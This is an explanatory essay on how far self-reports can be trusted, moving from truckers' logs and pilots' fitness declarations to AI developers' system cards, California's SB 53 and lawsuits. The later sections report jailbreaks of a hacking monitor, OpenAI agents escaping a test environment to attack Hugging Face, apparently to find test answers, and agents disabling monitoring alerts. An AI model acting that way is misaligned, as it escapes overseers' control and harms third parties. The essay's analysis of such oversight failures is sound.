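Unlike laboratory volunteers, truck drivers can lose income by admitting that they are tired. US rules generally limit freight truck drivers to 11 hours of driving after 10 hours off duty, and long-haul drivers are typically paid by the mile or the load. For decades drivers recorded their own hours in paper logbooks, which were so easy to falsify that some people called them comic books.

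In surveys, between 40% and 75% of drivers admitted to breaking the limits, depending on how the survey defined a violation. At roadside inspections between 2004 and 2009, officials found violations serious enough to take the driver off the road in only 4% to 5% of cases. The Congressional Research Service gives both figures, but the gap between them doesn't measure how often drivers falsified their logs, because a survey can cover years of driving while an inspector sees about a week of records. A driver who broke the limit once a month could truthfully admit it in a survey and still pass most inspections with an honest log.

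In December 2017 the government began requiring electronic logging devices, which connect to the engine and record driving time automatically. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of Arkansas compared inspections before and after the change. According to Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, 6% of inspections found a violation of the hours rules before the requirement, 3.8% during an initial phase of light enforcement, and 2.5% once enforcement became strict.

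The fall in the number of violations found is good evidence that drivers changed their behaviour. The devices made violations harder to hide, so inspectors should have found more of them if drivers had kept driving the same hours. They found fewer, which means that drivers broke the limits less often or that some found new ways to hide violations.

Some carriers found new ways to falsify driving logs. In November 2026 the federal trucking agency removed 121 electronic logging devices from its approved list, and manufacturers withdrew another 12, according to Land Line's *A ‘historic’ crackdown*. Officials said that some carriers could phone a support line to have driving time wiped while the truck was moving, and that others uploaded false logs during an inspection. Some altered logs implied speeds of up to 130 miles per hour. Truck News' *Hours-of-service cheating hasn't disappeared in the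 ELD era. It has simply evolved* describes records that someone had apparently shifted by several days, hiding nearly 21 hours of driving until investigators compared them with fuel receipts.

An electronic log is an outside record (evidence that the reporter does not control) only if the driver and the carrier can't rewrite it. These cases show that a clean electronic log is weaker evidence of compliance than it first appears. They don't show how much of the fall to 2.5% was genuine, because nobody has measured how common such tampering was in 2018.

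The change provided much less evidence about fatigue. The US Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Accidents rose under light enforcement and fell by only 0.8% under strict enforcement. A later study by Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller used four million inspections to compare small carriers with eight large ones that had adopted the devices years earlier. According to a University of Arkansas summary, violations of the hours rules fell by 43% among carriers with a single truck, while their violations for speeding and other unsafe driving rose by 26%. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen. The researchers suggest that drivers were hurrying to cover the same distance in fewer hours.

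The crash totals don't show whether drivers were less tired than before. Fatigue might have fallen while faster driving caused enough crashes to cancel the benefit. It might have stayed the same, because driving fewer hours doesn't guarantee more sleep. Or fatigue might cause too few crashes for a change to show in the totals. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that up to 20% of truck and bus crashes involve a tired driver, but it also cites a National Academies panel that found too little information to support any reliable figure. Choosing between these explanations would require measurements of sleep or attention, which the logs don't contain.

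Even an honest log of a driver's hours can fail to show fatigue. In June 2014 a truck in New Jersey hit a stationary limousine bus, killing one passenger and seriously injuring four others. Before his shift, the truck driver had driven his own car for 12 hours from Georgia to Delaware. The rules counted those hours as his own time, so an honest log would not have shown them as work.

### A pilot's declaration of fitness

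US passenger airlines must get a statement from each pilot before a flight that the pilot is fit for duty. Suppose a pilot signs one at 10 p.m., lands badly at 5 a.m. and injures a passenger. The statement proves that she had a chance to decline the flight and did not take it. If messages on her phone show that she had been awake since the previous morning, the statement also helps to prove that she flew when she had reason to know she shouldn't.

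The pilot's declaration is poor evidence that she was fit to fly. The airline might get it admitted in a US jury trial, because the hearsay rule has an exception for people's statements about their own physical condition at the time they speak. That exception rests on the idea that people know how they feel. But the passenger's case concerns how well the pilot could fly, and the studies above show that feelings are a weak guide to attention. A declaration of fitness is essentially a rating of expected performance, which was the least informative rating the firefighters gave. The pilot also signs it at the start of the night, but the danger is greatest near the end.

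A pilot's signed declaration of fitness is also weak evidence because almost everybody signs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of pilots reporting for night flights are dangerously tired, and that 90% of the tired pilots and 99% of the others sign. The likelihood ratio of a signature is then about 0.91, which lowers the chance of dangerous fatigue from 10% to about 9%. A refusal would have a ratio of 10 and raise the chance to about 53%. To make the signature more informative, an airline has to make refusing easy, which depends on pay and discipline as well as on the wording of the form.

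Declarations of fitness can still improve safety even if they aren't good evidence. A pilot who must declare that she is fit may stop to think about how she slept, and the rules forbid an airline to let a pilot continue a duty period after she reports that she is too tired.

### Noticing one's own errors

An investigator may care more about whether people noticed their mistakes than whether they felt tired. The evidence on this is mixed. Sundelin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had slept too little for three nights were less aware of their errors on a test, while people who had missed a whole night were about as aware as rested people. This fits the suggestion that repeated short nights are harder to notice than a sleepless one.

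Tired people can also judge themselves too harshly. In another study that Sundelin and colleagues cite, nurses on night shifts were more pessimistic about their reaction times than the results justified. Experience with a task may help people judge their performance more accurately. Sleepy drivers' awareness of their impairment predicts how badly they drive, perhaps because they know what normal driving feels like and a drifting car gives them constant feedback. Feedback may also have helped the participants in the 2016 study, who saw their reaction time after every response.

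People who supervise AI systems often work without such feedback. Reviewing a coding agent's actions for eight hours, when nearly all of them are harmless, resembles the reaction-time test, with long monotonous stretches and an occasional signal that requires a response. But a reviewer who approves a harmful action may never find out, and may go on believing the shift went well. Boredom could also cause lapses in a well-rested reviewer, and asking about tiredness would not reveal them. If the laboratory results carry over, an employer would learn more by planting known bad actions in the queue and counting how many the reviewer caught than by asking at the end of the shift whether the reviewer had missed any.

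### What a fatigue report is worth to an investigator

The value of a fatigue report depends a lot on when the person made it. A driver who tells a dispatcher at midnight that he is too tired to go on is risking his pay, so he has little reason to lie. If he first mentions tiredness a week after a crash, he may be admitting that he should have stopped driving, or he may be making an excuse for running a red light. The first report deserves much more weight if the dispatcher's records confirm the time. Aviation's confidential reporting programme changes these incentives.

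Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% chance that an operator was lapsing during a shift. If the ratios from the 2016 study applied, a very low alertness rating at the time would raise this to about 51%, a middling rating would raise it to about 22%, and a very high rating would lower it to about 11%. A routine declaration of fitness, or no report at all, would hardly change the 20% estimate.

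An official report that doesn't mention fatigue is equally weak evidence that there was none. According to the Congressional Research Service, crash investigators usually aren't trained to recognise fatigue after the event, and hesitate to list it because they may have to defend the finding in court. Their reports therefore probably understate its role.

Investigators can do better by asking questions whose answers they can check. "When did you wake up?" is better than "Were you tired?" because phone records, rosters and receipts can confirm the answer. The answers need checking because people report their own sleep inaccurately even when they have no reason to mislead anyone. Fatigue researchers have built mathematical models that estimate alertness from sleep and work schedules, and the Federal Aviation Administration uses one when it assesses airlines' plans for managing fatigue. These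 models describe an average person, so they can show that a schedule was dangerous but can't prove that a particular worker was impaired.

A person's schedule should sometimes count for more than their own report of how alert they feel. When participants in the 2016 study had been awake for 20 to 28 hours and it was night by their body clocks, their average response took 0.57 seconds, slower than the threshold for a lapse. Among those who had also slept too little in earlier weeks, the average was 2.6 seconds. If an air traffic controller had been awake that long when she missed a call at 4 a.m., her sincere statement that she felt fine should barely change an investigator's estimate of how impaired she was.

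## AI developers' reports of safety tests and safeguards

An AI developer has test results, logs and staff who can check each sentence of a report before publication, while a tired controller who reports that she is fine has only her own feelings to go on. The developer's reports ought to be more accurate, but the developer also chooses which results to publish and how to word them. California law has limited that choice since January 2026.

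### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places the heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that, in a single incident, a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The law lists ten topics for the framework, including danger thresholds and the use of outside evaluators, but lets the developer decide what to say about them. The developer must follow its framework and publish any materially changed version, with reasons for the change, within 30 days.

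Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in a system card. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator can later compare the two versions.

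SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, and it forbids large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless error can still be a violation. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but does not face this penalty. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while the bill was pending.

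These rules don't cover most ordinary safety claims. The pharmacy developer's statement that its agent makes almost no dosing errors concerns harm to one patient at a time, so general consumer law would govern it.

A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, objected that the ban gives companies a reason not to discuss catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish their assessments, so they can't stay entirely silent. They seem more likely to be vague, since a statement like "we believe the risk is low" is hard to prove false.

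New York and the European Union have comparable rules, but New York's are not yet in force.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who receives the test results | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | The Commission's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
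| Prohibited falsehoods | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | False statements about the matters the act covers | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information supplied to the Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum EU fine for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million. The EU provision covers what a company tells the regulator, while California's also covers what it tells the public, for instance in an interview.

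### Sorting the claims in a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) accompanied a coding agent released on 5 February. Newer models have replaced the agent, but its release led to an early dispute under SB 53. This was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under the Preparedness Framework, its own set of risk thresholds.

Outsiders can check some of the card's claims by repeating the tests. CVE-Bench is a public set of 40 challenges in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of them, three times each, and reported a success rate of 90%, against 87% for the previous Codex model. Anyone with access to both models could rerun them, although OpenAI's filters might block requests and lower the score. The gap between the models is about three attempts out of 102, which is too small to show much, though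 OpenAI took it as a sign of slightly greater consistency.

The capture-the-flag test, in which a model breaks into deliberately vulnerable software, is harder to repeat. The puzzles are public, but an expert at OpenAI judged their difficulty and the company selected the set. The score also depends on a generous rule that counts a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that solves a puzzle on 20% of attempts would get credit for it about 93% of the time.

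Other results depend on material that only OpenAI and its partners hold, including a simulated network for testing attacks, unpublished biology questions, and difficult examples drawn from users' conversations. OpenAI has good reasons to keep this material private, because published questions can leak into training data and the conversations belong to users. One of these results concerns an automated monitor that reads requests and answers about hacking. On deliberately hard examples, the monitor caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have caught, and only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were true positives. These figures are believable because a company inventing numbers would probably choose more flattering ones, but readers can't tell how closely the examples resemble what real attackers type.

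Some of the card's most important claims are too vague to disprove. OpenAI believed that the risk of undiscovered ways around its safeguards was "sufficiently minimized", and that its internal monitoring suggested a "low propensity for misalignment", meaning that the model seldom pursued aims its developers did not intend. It gave no number above which the risk or the propensity would be too high. The test results limit what OpenAI can plausibly say about the model, but OpenAI justified the release with these judgements. A regulator could prove them misleading only by showing that OpenAI's staff believed otherwise or had no reasonable basis for them.

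### How the claims fare when outsiders check

The card includes one direct comparison between OpenAI's conclusion and an outside test. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the hacking monitor. They found six universal jailbreaks, each of which got forbidden answers to all six sample requests. OpenAI concluded that bypassing the monitor took a lot of effort.

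The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. The jailbreak used a single message and, with up to 200 tries per request, succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests. If every try had the same chance of success, that chance would be less than 1%, so an attacker would need to be persistent, and OpenAI might notice the repeated attempts. Still, ten hours is far less than the 229 hours per jailbreak that the red-teamers' total implies. OpenAI noted that skilled teams succeeded faster, and skilled attackers are the ones it most needs to stop.

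Outsiders have also compared developers' conduct with their written commitments. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) reports findings by the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. xAI had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a public honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. Google released an updated reasoning mode that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test, and at first cited its risk evaluations of the earlier model.

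The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules and looks for violations, so its list can't show how often developers keep their commitments. The xAI case is the easiest to check because xAI had committed to a number on a public test. A breach of a vaguer policy would have been harder to detect, which gives companies a reason to avoid numerical commitments. Gallagher also cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that outside assessments of compliance are still limited.

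Even accurate reports of well-run tests may not support the conclusions that regulators want. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that watching a model's behaviour can show that it has a capability but cannot show that it has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model without one, so a passed test has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two possibilities.

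The argument is weaker if models hide their objectives imperfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a hidden objective passes a set of tests 70% of the time and a harmless model passes 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio for passing is then about 0.71, so a pass lowers a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective to about 7%. That is some evidence, but far less than a long list of passed tests appears to provide. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI similarly treats a single round of capability testing as showing the least a model can do, because better tools or prompts may draw out more.

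Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine models' internal workings as well. They cite an experiment in which simple classifiers, applied to a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone, and outside evaluators rarely have the access required. Of the seven laws and policies they compare most closely, they rate SB 53 the hardest to verify. That rating fairly describes the evidence behind a claim that a model is safe, but SB 53 requires an honest summary of what the developer did, not proof that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu are also wrong to say that the law dropped civil penalties, since it kept a smaller one.

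### The Midas Project's two allegations against OpenAI

Within a week of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the group argued the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against deception or disobedience by a model that reached High cybersecurity capability, and that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

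OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and experts had found no such ability in this model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, wrote that he did not find the wording ambiguous.

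OpenAI's own system card weakens its reply. The company had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It treated the model as High for hacking ability because it could not rule that level out, but for autonomy it took a lack of evidence as reason enough not to apply the safeguards. The card also reports that US government testers saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. This makes the lack of evidence less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model could work alone for long periods.

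The good-faith exception might not protect OpenAI if its reading of the framework is wrong, because the exception covers false statements, and failing to follow one's own framework is a separate violation with no such exception. A sincere misreading might reduce the penalty, since the amount depends on severity. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether the company had put these safeguards in place.

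The second allegation, on 14 September, concerned the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had published in May as its framework under SB 53. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with three tiers of severity for each except manipulation. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project found that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to three releases after May, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted the law.

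The framework's text partly supports each side. OpenAI promises to use tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. But it also states without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments made under its framework, including their results. If OpenAI assessed loss-of-control risk for Astra, it should have published a summary somewhere, whether or not it assigned a tier. If it did not assess that risk, it had to show that its framework allowed the omission.

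The missing tier hardly affects what a reader learns about cyberattack risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, which is close to the new framework's description of tier 3. The Preparedness Framework covers only part of loss of control, under AI self-improvement. The allegation is therefore strongest for loss of control, the risk that OpenAI's own runaway agents had just made prominent.

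Publishing two frameworks also makes it harder to know which promises the law enforces. According to Gallagher, Anthropic did this too before SB 53 took effect, keeping its detailed safety policy voluntary and writing a less detailed one to comply with the law. Calling the detailed policy voluntary may not exempt it, because the California Legislature defined a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General could argue that the policy qualifies. The law's ban on misleading statements applies to both documents.

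California has announced no finding on either allegation. The Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October, but the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, alongside broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November on two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported.

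### How a safety promise becomes evidence of deception

An inaccurate safety claim can be deceptive under US consumer law even if it was an honest and reasonable mistake, which SB 53 excuses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and the agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the test is also whether a statement is likely to deceive.

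The agency or state has to prove what the company said and that it was untrue or misleading. The first is easy because the company published the statement, but the second usually requires the company's own records. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, its Attorney General's Office alleged the company's public statements from personal knowledge and everything else "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what a party suspects but has not yet proved.

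Subpoenas and lawsuits can supply those records. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The documents sought included marketing materials and records of security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. With these documents, investigators can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time. The inquiry has produced no public finding against either company.

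If the FTC finds deception, it usually responds to a first offence with an order rather than a fine, but breaking that order can be expensive. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order.

The wording of a claim affects how easily records can disprove it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state alleges OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and with constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The claim of constant oversight can be checked against logs and staff rosters. No court has ruled on the state's allegation. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it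 out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

A promise about the future is harder to use. If a company says "We will test every model before release" and later skips a test, the promise was not necessarily a lie, because the company may have meant it at the time. SB 53 partly addresses this by penalising large developers that break their frameworks, whatever they intended when they wrote them.

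Statements of opinion can also mislead. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a company that told investors "we believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead them if it had not consulted a lawyer, because investors would assume the belief had some such basis. Courts may not apply that reasoning to system cards. If they did, a developer that wrote "we believe the risk is sufficiently minimized" would have to show that it had done the kind of work a reader would expect to support that statement.

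Disclosing a weakness in its safeguards can help a developer defend against one legal claim but provide evidence for another. OpenAI stated in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that its internal monitoring could not prevent harm in the way a full safeguards report would require. That statement makes it difficult to argue that the card misled readers about the monitoring. But if the model had caused harm that better monitoring would have stopped, an injured person could have used the statement to show that OpenAI knew about the weakness.

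### When a test report is evidence of care

A test report is good evidence of care if the test could have gone badly and the developer acted on the result. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex card, for example, OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to try to delete or overwrite work when a user edited files alongside them. It trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, rewarded it for leaving those edits alone, and built a test to measure the change. In its biology tests, OpenAI also counted refusals as correct answers when judging whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. This makes a model look more dangerous, so a company that only wanted a clean report would not have done it.

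The six jailbreaks are more ambiguous evidence. OpenAI decided that they should not block the release and promised to fix them. The report shows that OpenAI looked for weaknesses and disclosed them, but only later records can confirm whether it fixed them.

A test result that suits the developer deserves less weight when the opposite result would have hurt the developer's interests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, said that its original version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the company might have had to slow down if a model crossed a threshold. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but outsiders cannot easily check whether he is right.

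Suppose the pharmacy developer published a test report showing one dosing error in every thousand orders. If its records showed that it had postponed the launch when the rate was twenty in a thousand, the report would be good evidence of care. If it had set the launch date before testing began and would have released the agent whatever the tests found, the report would be evidence only that someone ran the tests and wrote them up. If the tests had found tenfold overdoses that nobody corrected, the patient's lawyer would use the report in court as evidence against the developer.

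## AI developers' reports of incidents, and lawsuits built on them

A developer usually holds every record of its own safety tests. When its product harms an outsider, the victim, a bystander or the police may also hold records, and can compare them with what the developer reports. Officials caught Cruise, a robotaxi company, leaving the worst part of a crash out of its account. OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company, and California is now suing OpenAI, using that admission and many of its other statements.

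### The Cruise crash

In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her along the road.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next day, because the car had filmed it. Cruise's report to the federal road-safety regulator described the collision but left out the dragging. Staff also met state officials and played them the video. Cruise later maintained that it had shown the whole recording, while California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part before the car moved again. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had meant to rely on the video instead of describing the dragging themselves, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly.

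Within weeks of the crash, the department obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. The federal regulator later penalised Cruise for its incomplete reports. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a criminal fine. The prosecutors treated the report as false even though its main fault was an omission.

The video belonged to Cruise, so it became an outside record only when officials got their own copy. Cruise could not have kept the dragging secret for long, since the woman survived and rescuers had freed her from under the car. But a regulator with only the written report would have had no reason to suspect that it left anything out.

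### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test.

Hugging Face went public first, on 16 July, with *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes an intrusion that AI agents carried out on their own. The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, shut it down and told law enforcement. It had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know whose model was responsible.

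Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype, had carried out the attack. It acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack when the two companies' teams made contact. It also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, gave a fuller and less flattering account. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's later reconstruction dated the agents' actions to 9–13 July. Together, these sources give the following sequence.

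| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, then resumes testing | OpenAI's security team, which misses the wider problem |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not whose models did it |
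| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

Like Cruise's report, OpenAI's first announcement left out facts that some employees knew, namely the sighting in late May and the security incident of 5 July. But Cruise's staff had the video when they wrote to the regulator, whereas the leaders who handled OpenAI's incident of 5 July did not know what the other team's observations meant. OpenAI also called its findings preliminary, promised a full report and published one five weeks later. No evidence has emerged that the people who wrote the July announcement were hiding what the August report revealed.

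The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, by OpenAI's own claim, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later. But OpenAI's published account is that its own alert started the investigation and that it notified Hugging Face. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI recognised its agents' work from the post of 16 July, which named no developer. The companies' emails should show who contacted whom. In either account, OpenAI's monitoring failed to stop the attack while it was happening.

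OpenAI's admission that its models were responsible is strong evidence that they were, because a company has almost no reason to take the blame for someone else's break-in. The admission is weaker evidence that OpenAI would have been as open if nobody else had noticed. By 21 July Hugging Face had a detailed log and had gone to the police, so OpenAI could expect investigators to reach the same conclusion eventually.

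In the August account, OpenAI said that its current monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This claim deserves particular caution because OpenAI also said that, while investigating, it had used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting the kinds of behaviour involved. A monitor adjusted after an attack will probably do better at detecting that attack than the next one. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI check its understanding of the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published their own report on the models' behaviour.

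### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law, reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

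| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), causing death or injury | No injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Far below the law's scale for catastrophe |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no injury |
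| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

In the break-in, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. SB 53 lists both as conduct that can be part of a catastrophic risk, but nobody has alleged harm anywhere near the law's threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

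The deception category comes closest. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is open to question, because the law excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. KQED pointed out that nobody had told the models to leave the test environment or attack another company. But the category also requires deception, and a model can get past a barrier without deceiving anyone. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state considered the hack to be below the law's reporting threshold.

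If the same agents had disrupted a hospital's computers and injured one patient by doing so, OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control causing injury. The duty to report therefore depends on what the models happen to damage as well as on how badly the developer lost control. A near miss that reveals a serious weakness can go unreported even though a less alarming failure that injures someone must be reported.

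A later episode looks closer to the deception category. The Associated Press, citing the complaint, reported that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Because these agents were in actual use, the exclusion for tests may not apply. The law would require a report if the agents had used deception and shown materially increased catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law.

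A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI contacted law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face attack. No law required the company to tell the public, although California requires companies that have been hacked to disclose data breaches. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it.

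### OpenAI's words in California's complaint

Other states had also drawn on OpenAI's disclosures. City & State PA (2026) reported that a coalition of attorneys general relied on "facts already in the public record" when it told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a letter that the company may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. At that stage, the coalition used the disclosures only to demand answers.

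California's complaint, filed on 16 November, uses them to argue that OpenAI is liable. Like Florida's earlier suit, it makes its factual allegations on information and belief. Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI has withheld many of the records he asked for. The state therefore relies heavily on what OpenAI has published or told investigators. California's courts, like federal courts, generally let a party use its opponent's own statements as evidence against it.

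The deception claim is based on OpenAI's earlier assurances. The state alleges that the company misled users and the public by repeatedly saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments that they could not escape. Some of the proof comes from OpenAI's August account, in which the company concedes that the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the tests that led to the attack, and that it had not extended its strongest safeguards to all its internal tests.

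OpenAI could answer that its assurances were broadly accurate because, according to the August account, it was already monitoring many of its largest training runs and a significant majority of its employees' use of coding agents. A court may have to decide whether an ordinary reader would assume that "robust monitoring" covered tests of hacking ability with the safeguards turned down. This part of the state's case would be much harder to make if OpenAI had said publicly which tests it did not monitor.

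The state also argues that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, which suggests that it could not have seen it coming. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports both the state's argument and OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot". A general warning that AI may one day attack computers doesn't prove that OpenAI knew its own test environment was unsafe. The sighting in late May is better evidence, because it concerned OpenAI's own agents and came weeks before the attack. Its weight depends on whether that team told anyone who could have stopped the tests.

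The most damaging admission the complaint alleges is that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of its agents in tests on more than 80 occasions. The state treats this as proof that the Hugging Face incident was part of a pattern, and suggests that the known attacks may be only "the tip of the iceberg". According to IBTimes UK's report on the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents when the state filed the suit. If the figures are right, OpenAI had published about a third of the incidents it admitted to investigators.

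The figure of 80 incidents proves less than some descriptions of it imply. It is OpenAI's own count, and International Business Times UK noted that it does not represent 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that reached a website it should not have visited might count as a loss of control, as would the break-in at Hugging Face. Bonta's statement that Hugging Face was "only one of 80 known incidents" is accurate but makes the incidents sound more alike than they may have been. The total also doesn't show how many incidents OpenAI knew about before July. Those earlier incidents would help to prove that the attack was foreseeable, while later ones would help to prove that the danger continues.

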